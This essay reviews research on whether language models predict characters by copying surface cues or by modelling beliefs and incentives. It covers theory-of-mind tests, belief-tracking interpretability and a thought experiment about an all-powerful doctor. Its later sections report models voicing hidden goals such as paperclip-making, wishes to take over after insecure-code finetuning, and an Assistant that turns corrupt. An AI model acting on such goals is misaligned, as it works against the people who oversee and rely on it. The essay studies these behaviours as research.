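In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can require more intelligence than writing it. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a reader who has seen only the product must factor it to predict the rest, which is far harder. Likewise, people make mistakes without trying, but predicting a person's mistakes requires knowing that person well. An actress who can reproduce someone's errors need not be error-prone herself. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

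He used "imitator" to mean something that works like the person it imitates. A process imitator doesn't have to work that way, because it could figure out exactly why the minister obeys the courts without being inclined to obey them itself.

Critics agreed that training keeps rewarding better predictions beyond human ability, but thought we can infer little from this about what a model with limited resources will learn. One pointed out that the easiest way to predict someone's systematic mistakes is often to copy the process that causes them, while random mistakes are rarely worth predicting. Another imagined playing rock-paper-scissors after seeing the opponent's move in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a trained player may just guess and win a third of the time.

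Some critics also objected to the comparison with humans, since human brains may learn by prediction too. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes *predictive coding*, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself to predict better. If the theory is right, learning by prediction is compatible with thinking like a human but does not guarantee it.

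A model may also get some of its intelligence from copying people's reasoning. Suppose a clerk in a story reasons that the auditor comes only in March and nobody else checks the till. A model could apply the same steps to another character and reach a sensible conclusion for the same reason the clerk did. It would then be both copying text and modeling incentives, so the two kinds of imitator are less distinct than the minister's story suggests.

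In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Yudkowsky's actress. They studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts which move a human chess player with a given rating will make. They chose positions in which it predicted a serious mistake for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Then they used probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate whatever the player's rating. When Maia-2 predicted that a beginner would overlook a threat, it usually still represented the threat.

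Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns Maia-2's internal activity into a choice of move. With Maia-2 set to the weakest players' rating, its share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. They had trained the layer to choose the best moves, but most of the improvement remained when they trained it only on activity from the highest rating. Maia-2 evidently had most of the information it needed to play well even when it played badly.

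This supports Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting an error and being prone to it. The finding may not apply to every predictor of weak players, because Maia-2 uses the same network to predict strong players and has to recognize the threats to predict their moves. A language model is in a similar position to Maia-2, since its training text includes both people who notice that nobody can stop them and people who never consider it.

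### What ordinary writing can teach about accountability

Everyday text is well suited to teaching a model how accountability affects behavior. It shows the same people with and without supervision, such as when a manager goes on vacation or a polite colleague comments anonymously online. Writers describe these situations in many ways, so no single word marks all of them. A model can also improve gradually, first learning that witnesses matter and later that some witnesses are too frightened to speak.

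Absolute rulers appear in text much less often than clerks do, and words such as "emperor" and "tyrant" usually accompany them. A model can therefore get most of the predictive benefit of understanding these rulers by relying on those words. The same model could work out a clerk's incentives to predict what the clerk will do, yet use only word cues to predict what an emperor will do.

Learning how people generally respond to accountability is also easier than learning why a particular person behaves well. A model can learn that 40% of people hold back when nobody can punish them without learning to tell which ones will. To predict what individuals do, it needs text that connects earlier signs of a person's motives to their later behavior. For example, training on a novel in which a trusted clerk steals as soon as the auditor retires rewards the model for using signs of the clerk's motives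 in the early chapters to predict the theft.

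## Whether language models represent what people believe and want

To predict that a trusted clerk in a novel will steal once the auditor retires, a process imitator has to track at least whether the clerk has heard about the retirement and how much he wants the money. If the novel states neither, the model needs internal patterns that represent the clerk's beliefs and goals and affect what it predicts he will do.

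Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model predicting the next word sometimes infers a rough, partial version of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer or of people in the text. What it infers then shapes what it writes, much as people's beliefs and desires shape what they say. Andreas calls this modeling agents "in a narrow sense", because the model only predicts how an agent's observations, inner states and actions are related.

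In one of Andreas's examples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong.

Andreas also trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of authors. One kind believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, contradictions included. The articles did not name their authors, but after five statements a probe could identify the kind of author from the network's activity with 98% accuracy. The network as a whole held neither set of beliefs, but when Andreas set that activity to the average for the first kind, 89% of its output matched that kind's beliefs.

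Andreas distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which depend on what it has observed, from its desires, which do not. Both affect what the agent does. When the minister learns that the courts have lost their power, a process imitator should therefore update its representation of her beliefs but not of her desires.

### The false-belief test

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel *theory of mind*. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket has separated Sally's belief from the facts. In another version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label.

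Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 such tasks to a series of models. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. The later journal article, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), counted a task as solved only if the model also got right three control scenarios in which the character's belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four scenarios. Under this stricter scoring, a newer version of GPT-3 solved only 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%. Many of the earlier successes may therefore not have depended on tracking beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) notes that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to pass the Sally test.

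Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to these tasks that should have changed GPT-3.5's answers. When Sam saw popcorn in a transparent bag labeled as chocolate, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed the bag held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a story where Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark himself thought the cat was in the basket.

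Ullman argued that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers rather than learned to multiply.

Some of these failures, however, may not come from poor reasoning about minds. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-bag story one step at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. People also do worse on Ullman's altered stories than on the originals, though not as badly as the models did.

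Later models pass most of these tests. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so that models could not have seen them in training. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reason before answering, handled most of them well. But they nearly always failed two kinds of story, in which a returning character can see where the object now is. In one, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude labelled this a classic false-belief task and predicted Adu would look on the chest.

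The researchers attribute these failures to difficulty in picturing the scene, but Claude's answer also looks like cue-copying. The story has all the usual parts of a false-belief test, except that the character can see the truth. A model could make the same mistake with the minister's powerless court.

The test had only one new story for each alteration, and results still vary widely between models. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a study of whether models can plan actions that give others particular beliefs, GPT-5 scored 32 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on false-belief tasks and 46 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well pass the altered stories that GPT-5 failed.

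### Matching behavior and matching computation

Researchers disagree about these results partly because they mean different things by having a theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish two meanings. A model *matches behavior* if it gives the same answers as people about what someone believes or wants, and *matches computation* if it also reaches those answers the way people do. They observe that most favorable findings are about behavior, while most critics ask about computation.

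A model can behave like a person without performing the same computation. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who hears that children pass a mirror test by touching a red dot on their forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test without recognizing itself.

They also warn that a company can raise its model's scores by training it on each published story the model got wrong, which may only add entries to a lookup table. Outsiders cannot rule this out for models whose training is secret.

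A surface imitator matches only human behavior, while a process imitator must also match the computation behind it, though not necessarily exactly. Psychologists disagree about what that computation is. Hu and colleagues list three proposals: people may work backward from actions using a theory of how minds produce them, imagine what they would do themselves, or go straight from visible features to a judgment about someone's state of mind. If the third proposal is right even some of the time, people are partly surface imitators of one another.

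Hu and colleagues recommend tests that keep the principle the same while changing the situation. In one benchmark, a program learns from scenes in which an agent saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit. The program then has to predict that the agent will go through a hole in a barrier rather than walk around the barrier. To test restraint in a similar way, researchers could train a model on examples of officials who grow bolder when an inspector retires, then ask it about officials whose inspector loses the power to fine them.

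### How a model looks up a belief

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) studied the computation directly, using probes on two models with about 7 billion parameters as they processed false-belief stories. The probes could detect both what was true in the story and what the main character believed, though they were better at the first. Altering the activity the probes identified also changed how well the models did on belief questions. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work by Bortoletto and others found that representations of other people's beliefs were more fragile than representations of the facts, and that even changes in wording that should not matter could disrupt the belief representations.

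In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how models find a character's belief when asked about it. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an assistant model with public weights. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

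As the model reads, it labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Where a drink appears, the model stores its label with those of the matching character and object. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the drink label stored with them, "second drink". It then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is now "tea", the first drink. They ran the model on the original story, but replaced its activity at the last token before the answer with its activity from the second story. They did this one layer at a time, where a layer is one of the network's successive stages of computation.

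Replacing the activity after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the activity contained the word itself. Replacing it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. This makes sense if the copied activity meant "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. If the model had only linked Carla's name with certain drinks, that would not explain the answer "beer".

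Some stories also stated whether one character could see the other. If Bob cannot see Carla, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes is in her cup. Prakash and colleagues took the model's internal activity for the sentence saying that Bob could see Carla and copied it into the model's processing of a story in which he could not. The model then answered with the drink Carla had poured. So the model represents who can see whom and uses this to work out what a character knows.

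This is strong evidence of a process behind the answers, but the stories are very simple. When neither character sees the other, a belief is just a record of who poured what, and a model could use the same method to track who owns which coat. Prakash and colleagues also analyzed only 80 stories at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly. They told the model directly who could see whom, whereas in a novel it would have to infer this from details such as a half-open door.

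### When a model recognizes a belief but does not use it

Even a model that represents a character's belief may ignore it when predicting what the character does. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the can or report the mold, and, once she has paid, whether paying was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

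| Model | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

The models nearly always recognized that Mary did not know about the mold, but they often predicted that she would report it. The scores well below 50% show that many of their errors were systematic. They predicted her behavior from information in the story that she could not have known.

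Asking a model to think step by step did not reliably help. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbor would keep away because the snake was dangerous, although the neighbor could not have known it was there. Reminding models of their own answer to the first question worked better, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behavior from 67.0% to 96.9% and its score for judging behavior from 24.9% to 84.1%.

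Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same gap in smaller open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognized what characters knew in 99.4% of cases but predicted their behavior correctly in only 28.9%, or 63.2% with a reminder. When it was shown solved examples instead of the reminder, its score for predicting behavior rose to 66.0%, but its score for judging behavior, which also requires using a character's beliefs, fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

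This gap could distort how models portray restraint. If a story mentions a hidden camera above the till, a model might have the clerk leave the money alone even though he does not know about the camera. The story would then make people who think they are unobserved look more honest than they are. A model might also correctly answer that the courts can no longer punish the minister, then write a scene in which she obeys them out of fear.

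Reminders also matter for experiments. If a researcher first asks whether anyone can punish the minister, the model may write a more calculating minister than if the researcher just asks for the next scene. Neither result is more genuine, but only the second shows whether the model takes her incentives into account without a reminder.

*SimpleToM* varies only what characters know. Some of its stories involve wrongdoing that nobody observed, but the questions are about the person unaware of it, not about whether the wrongdoer acts differently when nobody is watching.

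### Weighing honesty against kindness

Restraint usually involves a trade-off between goals, such as getting money and being fair. Cognitive scientists describe such trade-offs with formulas that give each goal a weight, choosing the weights that best fit people's decisions. *Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fitted such a formula to language models.

In their task, someone has baked a cake and asks a knowledgeable friend how it tasted. The friend privately gives it between one and five stars, then chooses among eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The total value of a reply is

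*U* = *w*₁*U*(informing) + *w*₂*U*(kindness) + *w*₃*U*(appearance).

The first term measures how well the reply conveys the friend's true opinion, and the second measures how good it makes the baker feel. The third measures how well it shows the baker that the friend is striking a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The friend chooses each reply with probability proportional to exp(α*U*), where *U* is the reply's total value and α measures how consistently the friend picks the best reply. With α = 4, a reply whose total value is 0.5 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely.

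In an earlier study, people asked to be both kind and informative about a bad cake tended to choose indirect replies such as "not amazing". The weight on appearance in that condition was 0.54, so concern for how they came across explained much of what they said.

Murthy and colleagues found that models that reason before answering gave more weight to appearing informative and less to appearing kind than models that do not, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because the comparison was partly between different releases, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a separate experiment with open models, the choice of starting model seemed to affect these weights more than the feedback data or training method did. But both starting models were already assistants, so this does not show that the weights came from predictive training.

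A model that only imitates surface patterns could get the same weights as people if it had been trained on enough tactful reviews. A better test would fit the weights in ordinary conversations, then tell the model that the baker will never hear the verdict. If the model is weighing these goals, kindness and concern for appearances should no longer affect its choice, and the same formula should still predict its replies.

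### Who can see, who can punish and what the character wants

The probability of punishment in the sanction calculation depends partly on who can see what an agent does. Prakash and colleagues provide good evidence that some models represent this in simple stories and use it to answer questions, but their questions were about what the watcher believes. A thief also has to consider whether the owner can see him and what the owner will do about it.

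There is less evidence about goals. The clearest early example in Andreas's survey is a network that Alec Radford and others trained in 2017 on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a reviewer wanted to praise or criticize a product, and predicted whether the review's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Setting the neuron to one extreme or the other made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews. But a reviewer's attitude, like a chess player's skill, shows throughout the text, so it is easier to learn than the minister's motive.

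*CoSToM* (2026) describes a more general way to look for desires and intentions. One copy of a model reads a dialogue, and the researchers insert the first copy's internal activity into a second copy, which answers questions about what the speakers want. A correct answer shows that the activity contained enough information to infer the desire, but the second copy may have made that inference itself.

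A model given an explicit goal may not fully act on it. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told models to be greedy, fair or selfless in a multi-round version of the ultimatum game. In some conditions the models also had to state their own or the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions. The models nearly always chose a strategy that suited their assigned character, but greedy and selfless players ended up with less extreme shares than the researchers expected. Yadav and colleagues suspect that post-training had made the models more moderate. If so, a model could represent a ruler's greed accurately and still write her as milder than she is.

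None of these studies looked for a representation of who can punish whom. Researchers could adapt the method of Prakash and colleagues by writing two versions of the minister's story, one in which the court can remove her from office and one in which it cannot. They would copy the model's activity for the sentence about the court's power from the second version into the first, then ask the model what she does with the newspaper. If the model derives her acts from her incentives, a minister described as fearful should switch from returning the newspaper to keeping it, while one who believes judges should have the final say should still return it. If both switch, the model probably treats a weak court as a cue for tyranny.

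## How a model extends a character to a position no human has held

Even if a model represents what a character believes, what she wants and who can punish her, it may still have to extrapolate what she would do in a position that no real person has held. The minister comes close to such a position, but her soldiers could still refuse her orders. Fiction can place characters in positions further from any that a real person has held.

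Suppose a language model is continuing a story about a doctor who has treated everyone in a small town for thirty years. She charges poor patients nothing and keeps everyone's secrets. When patients refuse treatment, she argues with them and then lets them go home. One morning she wakes up all-powerful. She can cure any illness by thinking about it, she needs no food, money or help, and nobody can harm or stop her. That afternoon a farmer with a failing heart tells her, as he has for years, that he doesn't want treatment. The model has to write what she does next.

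Unlike the minister, who wanted the newspaper's presses for herself, the doctor only wants to keep a patient alive. But her restraint has still weakened if she cures the farmer against his will, because she defers to him less than she used to.

### Four ways to continue the story

A model could keep the traits that the story has given the doctor. She has always let patients go home, so she lets the farmer go home. This works until two traits conflict. In the town, her kindness rarely conflicted with her respect for refusals, because she couldn't cure anyone who stayed away from her clinic. Now that she can, kindness might lead her to cure the farmer even though respect might stop her, so the model's choice could depend on whether the story last called her kind or respectful.

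The model could also base the character on the nearest precedent. If that is an emperor, she may take the farmer's refusal as an insult. Many slaveholders were considerate to their neighbors and brutal to the people they owned, so a model that draws on them might keep her gentle only toward people she still sees as equals. If it draws on religious texts, she may heal those who ask and punish those who turn away. None of these fits well. Emperors had to worry about poison, slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved, and people who wrote about gods could not observe one making decisions. Doctors in old asylums may be a better match, since they could treat patients without consent and often believed they were helping.

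Or the model could follow the conventions of a genre. In a superhero story she learns to use her gift responsibly, and in a comic fable she probably gives it back. In a story about the corruption of power, she might respect the farmer's wishes in the second chapter and override another patient's in the tenth, although her incentives are the same in both.

The fourth route is to recompute her choice from her goals and incentives. In the sanction calculation, let *G* be the value she places on saving the farmer and *m* the value she places on respecting his refusal. As a town doctor, she would probably have lost her license for treating him by force. If the probability was 0.9 and her license was worth 200 to her, *pL* was 180. Once she is all-powerful, *pL* is zero. *qV* is also zero because she no longer needs anyone's cooperation, which leaves *m* as her only reason not to treat him by force.

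| | As a town doctor | All-powerful |
|---|---|---|
| *G* = 100, *m* = 30 | 210, lets him go | 30, cures him |
| *G* = 100, *m* = 150 | 330, lets him go | 150, lets him go |
| *G* = 200, *m* = 30 | 210, lets him go | 30, cures him |
| *G* = 200, *m* = 150 | 330, lets him go | 150, cures him |

All four doctors behaved alike in the town, but only one still lets the farmer go home. The last doctor respects his wishes as much as the second does, but she overrides him because she cares more about whether he lives. Concern for others can therefore weaken restraint as well as support it.

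Recomputing is also harder than the table suggests, because her powers give her new options. She could cure the farmer in his sleep without telling him, or alter his mind so that he asks for the cure. Her thirty years in the town don't show whether she would count either as respecting his refusal.

The routes differ in what should change the story:

| Route | What the doctor does | What should change the prediction |
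|---|---|---|
| Keep her traits | What she has always done | Different adjectives |
| Borrow a precedent | What emperors, slaveholders, gods or asylum doctors did | A title, a palace or a temple |
| Follow the genre | Whatever the plot needs at that point | The tone, or the chapter number |
| Recompute | Whatever she prefers once *pL* and *qV* are zero | What she values, or a single person who can still stop her |

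One model may use all four, and it could switch between them from one scene to the next, as the models doing simple arithmetic switched between copying and computing.

Better text prediction does not always favor recomputing a character's choice. Every text about an all-powerful doctor is fiction, so a perfect predictor would predict what novelists write, and novelists often prefer a good plot to a plausible decision. The predictor might model the novelist's incentives very well, but it would recompute the doctor's choice only as far as novelists do.

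In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined a related problem. To get useful work from a purely predictive model, a user has to supply an opening that makes a useful continuation likely. If the opening calls for work that no human could have produced, the most likely author is an AI, and the model will predict what that AI would write. This could be dangerous if that AI has bad goals, so they suggested asking only for work that humans could plausibly have done. The doctor's story could have the same problem. The more convincingly it reads as the real diary of an all-powerful mind, the less likely it is that a human wrote it, and the more the model may draw on text about AI in its training data.

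### What the doctor is to the model

The pseudonymous author janus proposed in the essay *Simulators* (2022) that a model trained on prediction is a simulator, and that it simulates characters like the doctor. On this view, the model is a little like the laws of physics, which determine how a dropped cup falls without wanting it to break. The model could produce a gentle doctor and a tyrannical one from nearly the same opening. But this account leaves open whether the model has learned how people make decisions or how plots usually go.

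Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compared models to actors in *Role play with large language models* (2023), but said that a model, unlike an actor, may not commit to a single character. In their example, a model playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. A person playing honestly would keep one object in mind throughout, but if the user regenerates the model's final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Similarly, the model may never have settled whether the doctor respects her patients or merely fears losing her license. Several versions of the doctor fit the story so far, and whatever the model writes about the farmer narrows the range for later scenes.

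*the void* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, argues that the Assistant began as a nearly empty character. When researchers first had base models play a helpful AI assistant, the models had never read about a real one. One early method, which Marks and colleagues also describe, was to show the model fourteen sample conversations. The model had to fill in the rest from elsewhere, including science fiction and, in later years, reports about earlier chatbots, so the Assistant had the doctor's problem from the beginning.

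The persona selection model builds on these accounts, and its proponents have collected more evidence, some of it behavioral. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's answer with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The model seems to have borrowed it as a precedent for what an AI's secret goal would be.

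Findings from inside the models also suggest that post-training may select and adjust a character that the base model could already write. Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled whether the model behaved badly after certain kinds of training. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Another group found a direction in several models' activity that corresponds to being an assistant. In the base models, this direction already exists and seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find such reused patterns more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

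They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains. One extreme is what they call the shoggoth view, after a fictional monster that AI researchers often draw wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, so it could stop playing that role in an unfamiliar enough situation. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system, with no goals except those of the characters it runs.

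One experiment is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the operating-system view. A user says that a coin flip will decide whether the model solves a harmless probability problem or helps poison a city's water, and the model then has to continue the user's message. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an 88% probability to the result that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Across many versions, its base model usually gave each result about 50%. The preference appeared even though the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, which would leave most of the operating-system view intact.

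Two possibilities between these extremes matter for the doctor. The first is that the model swaps characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Likewise, a model might write the kind doctor until she becomes all-powerful and then switch to a tyrant with the same name, though nothing in the doctor's character would explain the change.

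The second is that the plot influences how she develops. Marks and colleagues worry that a model could write the Assistant as a character who is sincerely helpful at first and becomes corrupt later, like the chemistry teacher who becomes a drug lord in the television series *Breaking Bad*. The Assistant would not be planning this, so a researcher who examined its goals early on would find nothing wrong.

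### How a few facts can change a whole character

If a model picks characters that fit the text, a small piece of evidence about a character can change how the model portrays that character in areas that seem unrelated. Jan Betley and colleagues found an example in 2025 when they trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user. Some of the models then expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world, though none of the training examples mentioned such things. In later work, they trained a model to use archaic bird names, and its answers then gave the number of states in the United States as 38, as it was in the late nineteenth century.

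Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would have written the training examples. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely than average to be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century. In a variation on the first experiment, researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, so writing it was only a sign of following instructions. That model did not become broadly malicious, which supports the explanation.

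The doctor's first act as an all-powerful being could have the same effect. If she cures the farmer against his will, the model may infer that she is someone who overrides people, and later have her ban tobacco, choose people's spouses and silence her critics. This might not happen if the author wrote in the opening that she hated doing it and did it only because the farmer was delirious. Broad generalization is not a mistake in itself, since a human reader would draw similar conclusions, but one badly chosen example can determine much more of her later behavior than the author intended.

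Statements about a character can also change how a model plays it, without any examples of the behavior. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When they later told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on good and bad behavior by varying how often the pretraining text described AI systems showing each. Adding descriptions of either kind led to assistants that showed more of that behavior after post-training.

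Developers can therefore supply precedents that history lacks. Marks and colleagues recommend writing stories about AI characters who are comfortable with being switched off or with working alongside many copies of themselves, since few characters in existing fiction have these traits. A library of stories about all-powerful beings who respect refusals might make a model's doctor more restrained. But she might just be copying a new precedent, and then her restraint might not extend to powers the stories leave out.

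### Predicting people under new rules

Researchers can't check a prediction about an all-powerful doctor, but they can check whether models predict people well under rules that are missing from the data. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) starts with a problem like the choice between the four routes. Suppose people who divide $20 in a dictator game give away between $6 and $9. A model told to offer a random amount in that range will match them perfectly, but it can't follow the instruction when there is only $5 to divide. A model told that it is self-interested but fair may also match them, and it can still play the $5 game, a difference that appears only when researchers change the game.

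Manning and Horton's main tests use a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton told copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths, then chose the mixture that best matched a set of fewer than 200 human answers. Copies given other instructions, such as to play as historical figures, sometimes matched people in one version of the game but failed to in others.

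They then generated 883,320 new games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the instructed copies assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without instructions, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic equilibrium did. The uninstructed model therefore seems to have predicted people slightly less well than the equilibrium. This is good evidence that a language model can apply a reason for acting to unfamiliar rules when someone supplies the reason, but weaker evidence that it finds the right reason by itself.

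In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract such reasons from records of people's behavior. One language model read the records and scored each person on traits such as how sharply they stopped contributing after others had let them down. A second model used these profiles to simulate new people playing under new rules. In the table, 0 means the simulated results were no closer to the real ones than an uninformed guess, and 100 means they were about as close as results from a second group of people would be.

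| Game | Most useful trait | With that trait | Without a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Withdraws when others behave badly | 65.5 | −1.0 |
| Three-way bargaining | Proposes large package deals | 77.5 | 40.5 |
| Money requests | Responds to the payoffs | 73.5 | 12.2 |

A single well-chosen trait did at least as well as a profile listing every trait the record supported. This is somewhat encouraging for the first route because it suggests that a short description can carry over to new rules if it names the right trait, though a biographer who calls the doctor "kind" may have named the wrong one.

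Two further results are less encouraging. When Na and colleagues used the trait from the money-request game to simulate public goods games, the score fell to −68.0, far worse than using no profile. Traits that make simulations more accurate in one kind of situation can make them less accurate in another, and running a clinic surely differs more from ruling the world than one laboratory game differs from another. The high score for money requests also comes from pooling many versions of the game. When the researchers compared simulated and human choices in each version separately, simulations without a profile did better. A simulation can therefore get the overall mix of choices right but get people's response to a particular rule wrong, and the doctor's story depends on that kind of response.

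Training a model directly on human choices can create the same illusion of understanding. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model of the same name on transcripts of psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well across 160 experiments, and the training also improved its predictions on tasks outside the training data. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that it was exploiting statistical patterns in the answers. They replaced the instructions in multiple-choice tasks with "Please choose option A". A model that understood the instruction would have chosen A every time, but Centaur kept favoring the answers people had given to the original questions. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compared it to an overprepared student who has learned to guess correct answers without understanding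 the material.

Centaur may have learned that the exact instructions hardly matter, because the people in its training data nearly always did the task in front of them. The test therefore doesn't show that language models in general ignore instructions. But a model trained on many records of ordinary doctors could disregard a change in the doctor's power in the same way, since that is also a change in the rules.

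*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a similar doubt about a task that separates planning from habit. A player's first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and some places give better rewards. Planners consider whether a reward followed the usual path or the rare one, while habitual players repeat whichever choice was rewarded. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of planners, habitual players and people in between, although nobody built a planning mechanism into it. This doesn't prove that Centaur plans, but it may have learned to, as the Othello models learned to represent a board that nobody had built into them.

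The doctor is also one particular person, and models are poor at predicting individuals. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on about 26 million choices by 208,021 people. Giving the models facts such as a person's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results hardly improved their predictions of that person's choices. Such facts contain little information about motives, so a rich biography of the doctor might help more.

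The same study found that base models predicted people better than the assistants made from them in almost every comparison. The differences were small on average but grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next. An assistant's version of the doctor may therefore be less human than its base model's. But the people in all of these experiments were ordinary participants playing for modest sums, and none of them had power over everyone else.

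### Does an AI need human motives to behave safely?

An AI might extend its good conduct to new situations in a strange way and still do the right thing there. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith uses this possibility to answer the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training gives AI systems a tangle of alien drives, that the world they would most like is worthless to humans, and that a superintelligence could create that world.

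Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but thinks the argument asks for too much. An AI would need nearly perfect values if people let it reshape the world as it pleased. He would rather build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such an AI has to recognize certain actions as unacceptable and reject them, even when they would help it reach a goal, but it doesn't have to want the right future.

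He illustrates this with two AI systems, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behavior throughout training. If the first AI is safe because it refuses to lie its way into power, the second is safe too as long as schmonesty also forbids those lies, even if the two concepts disagree about some bizarre cases. People's ideas of honesty also differ a little, and we still trust more than one person to be honest in a crisis.

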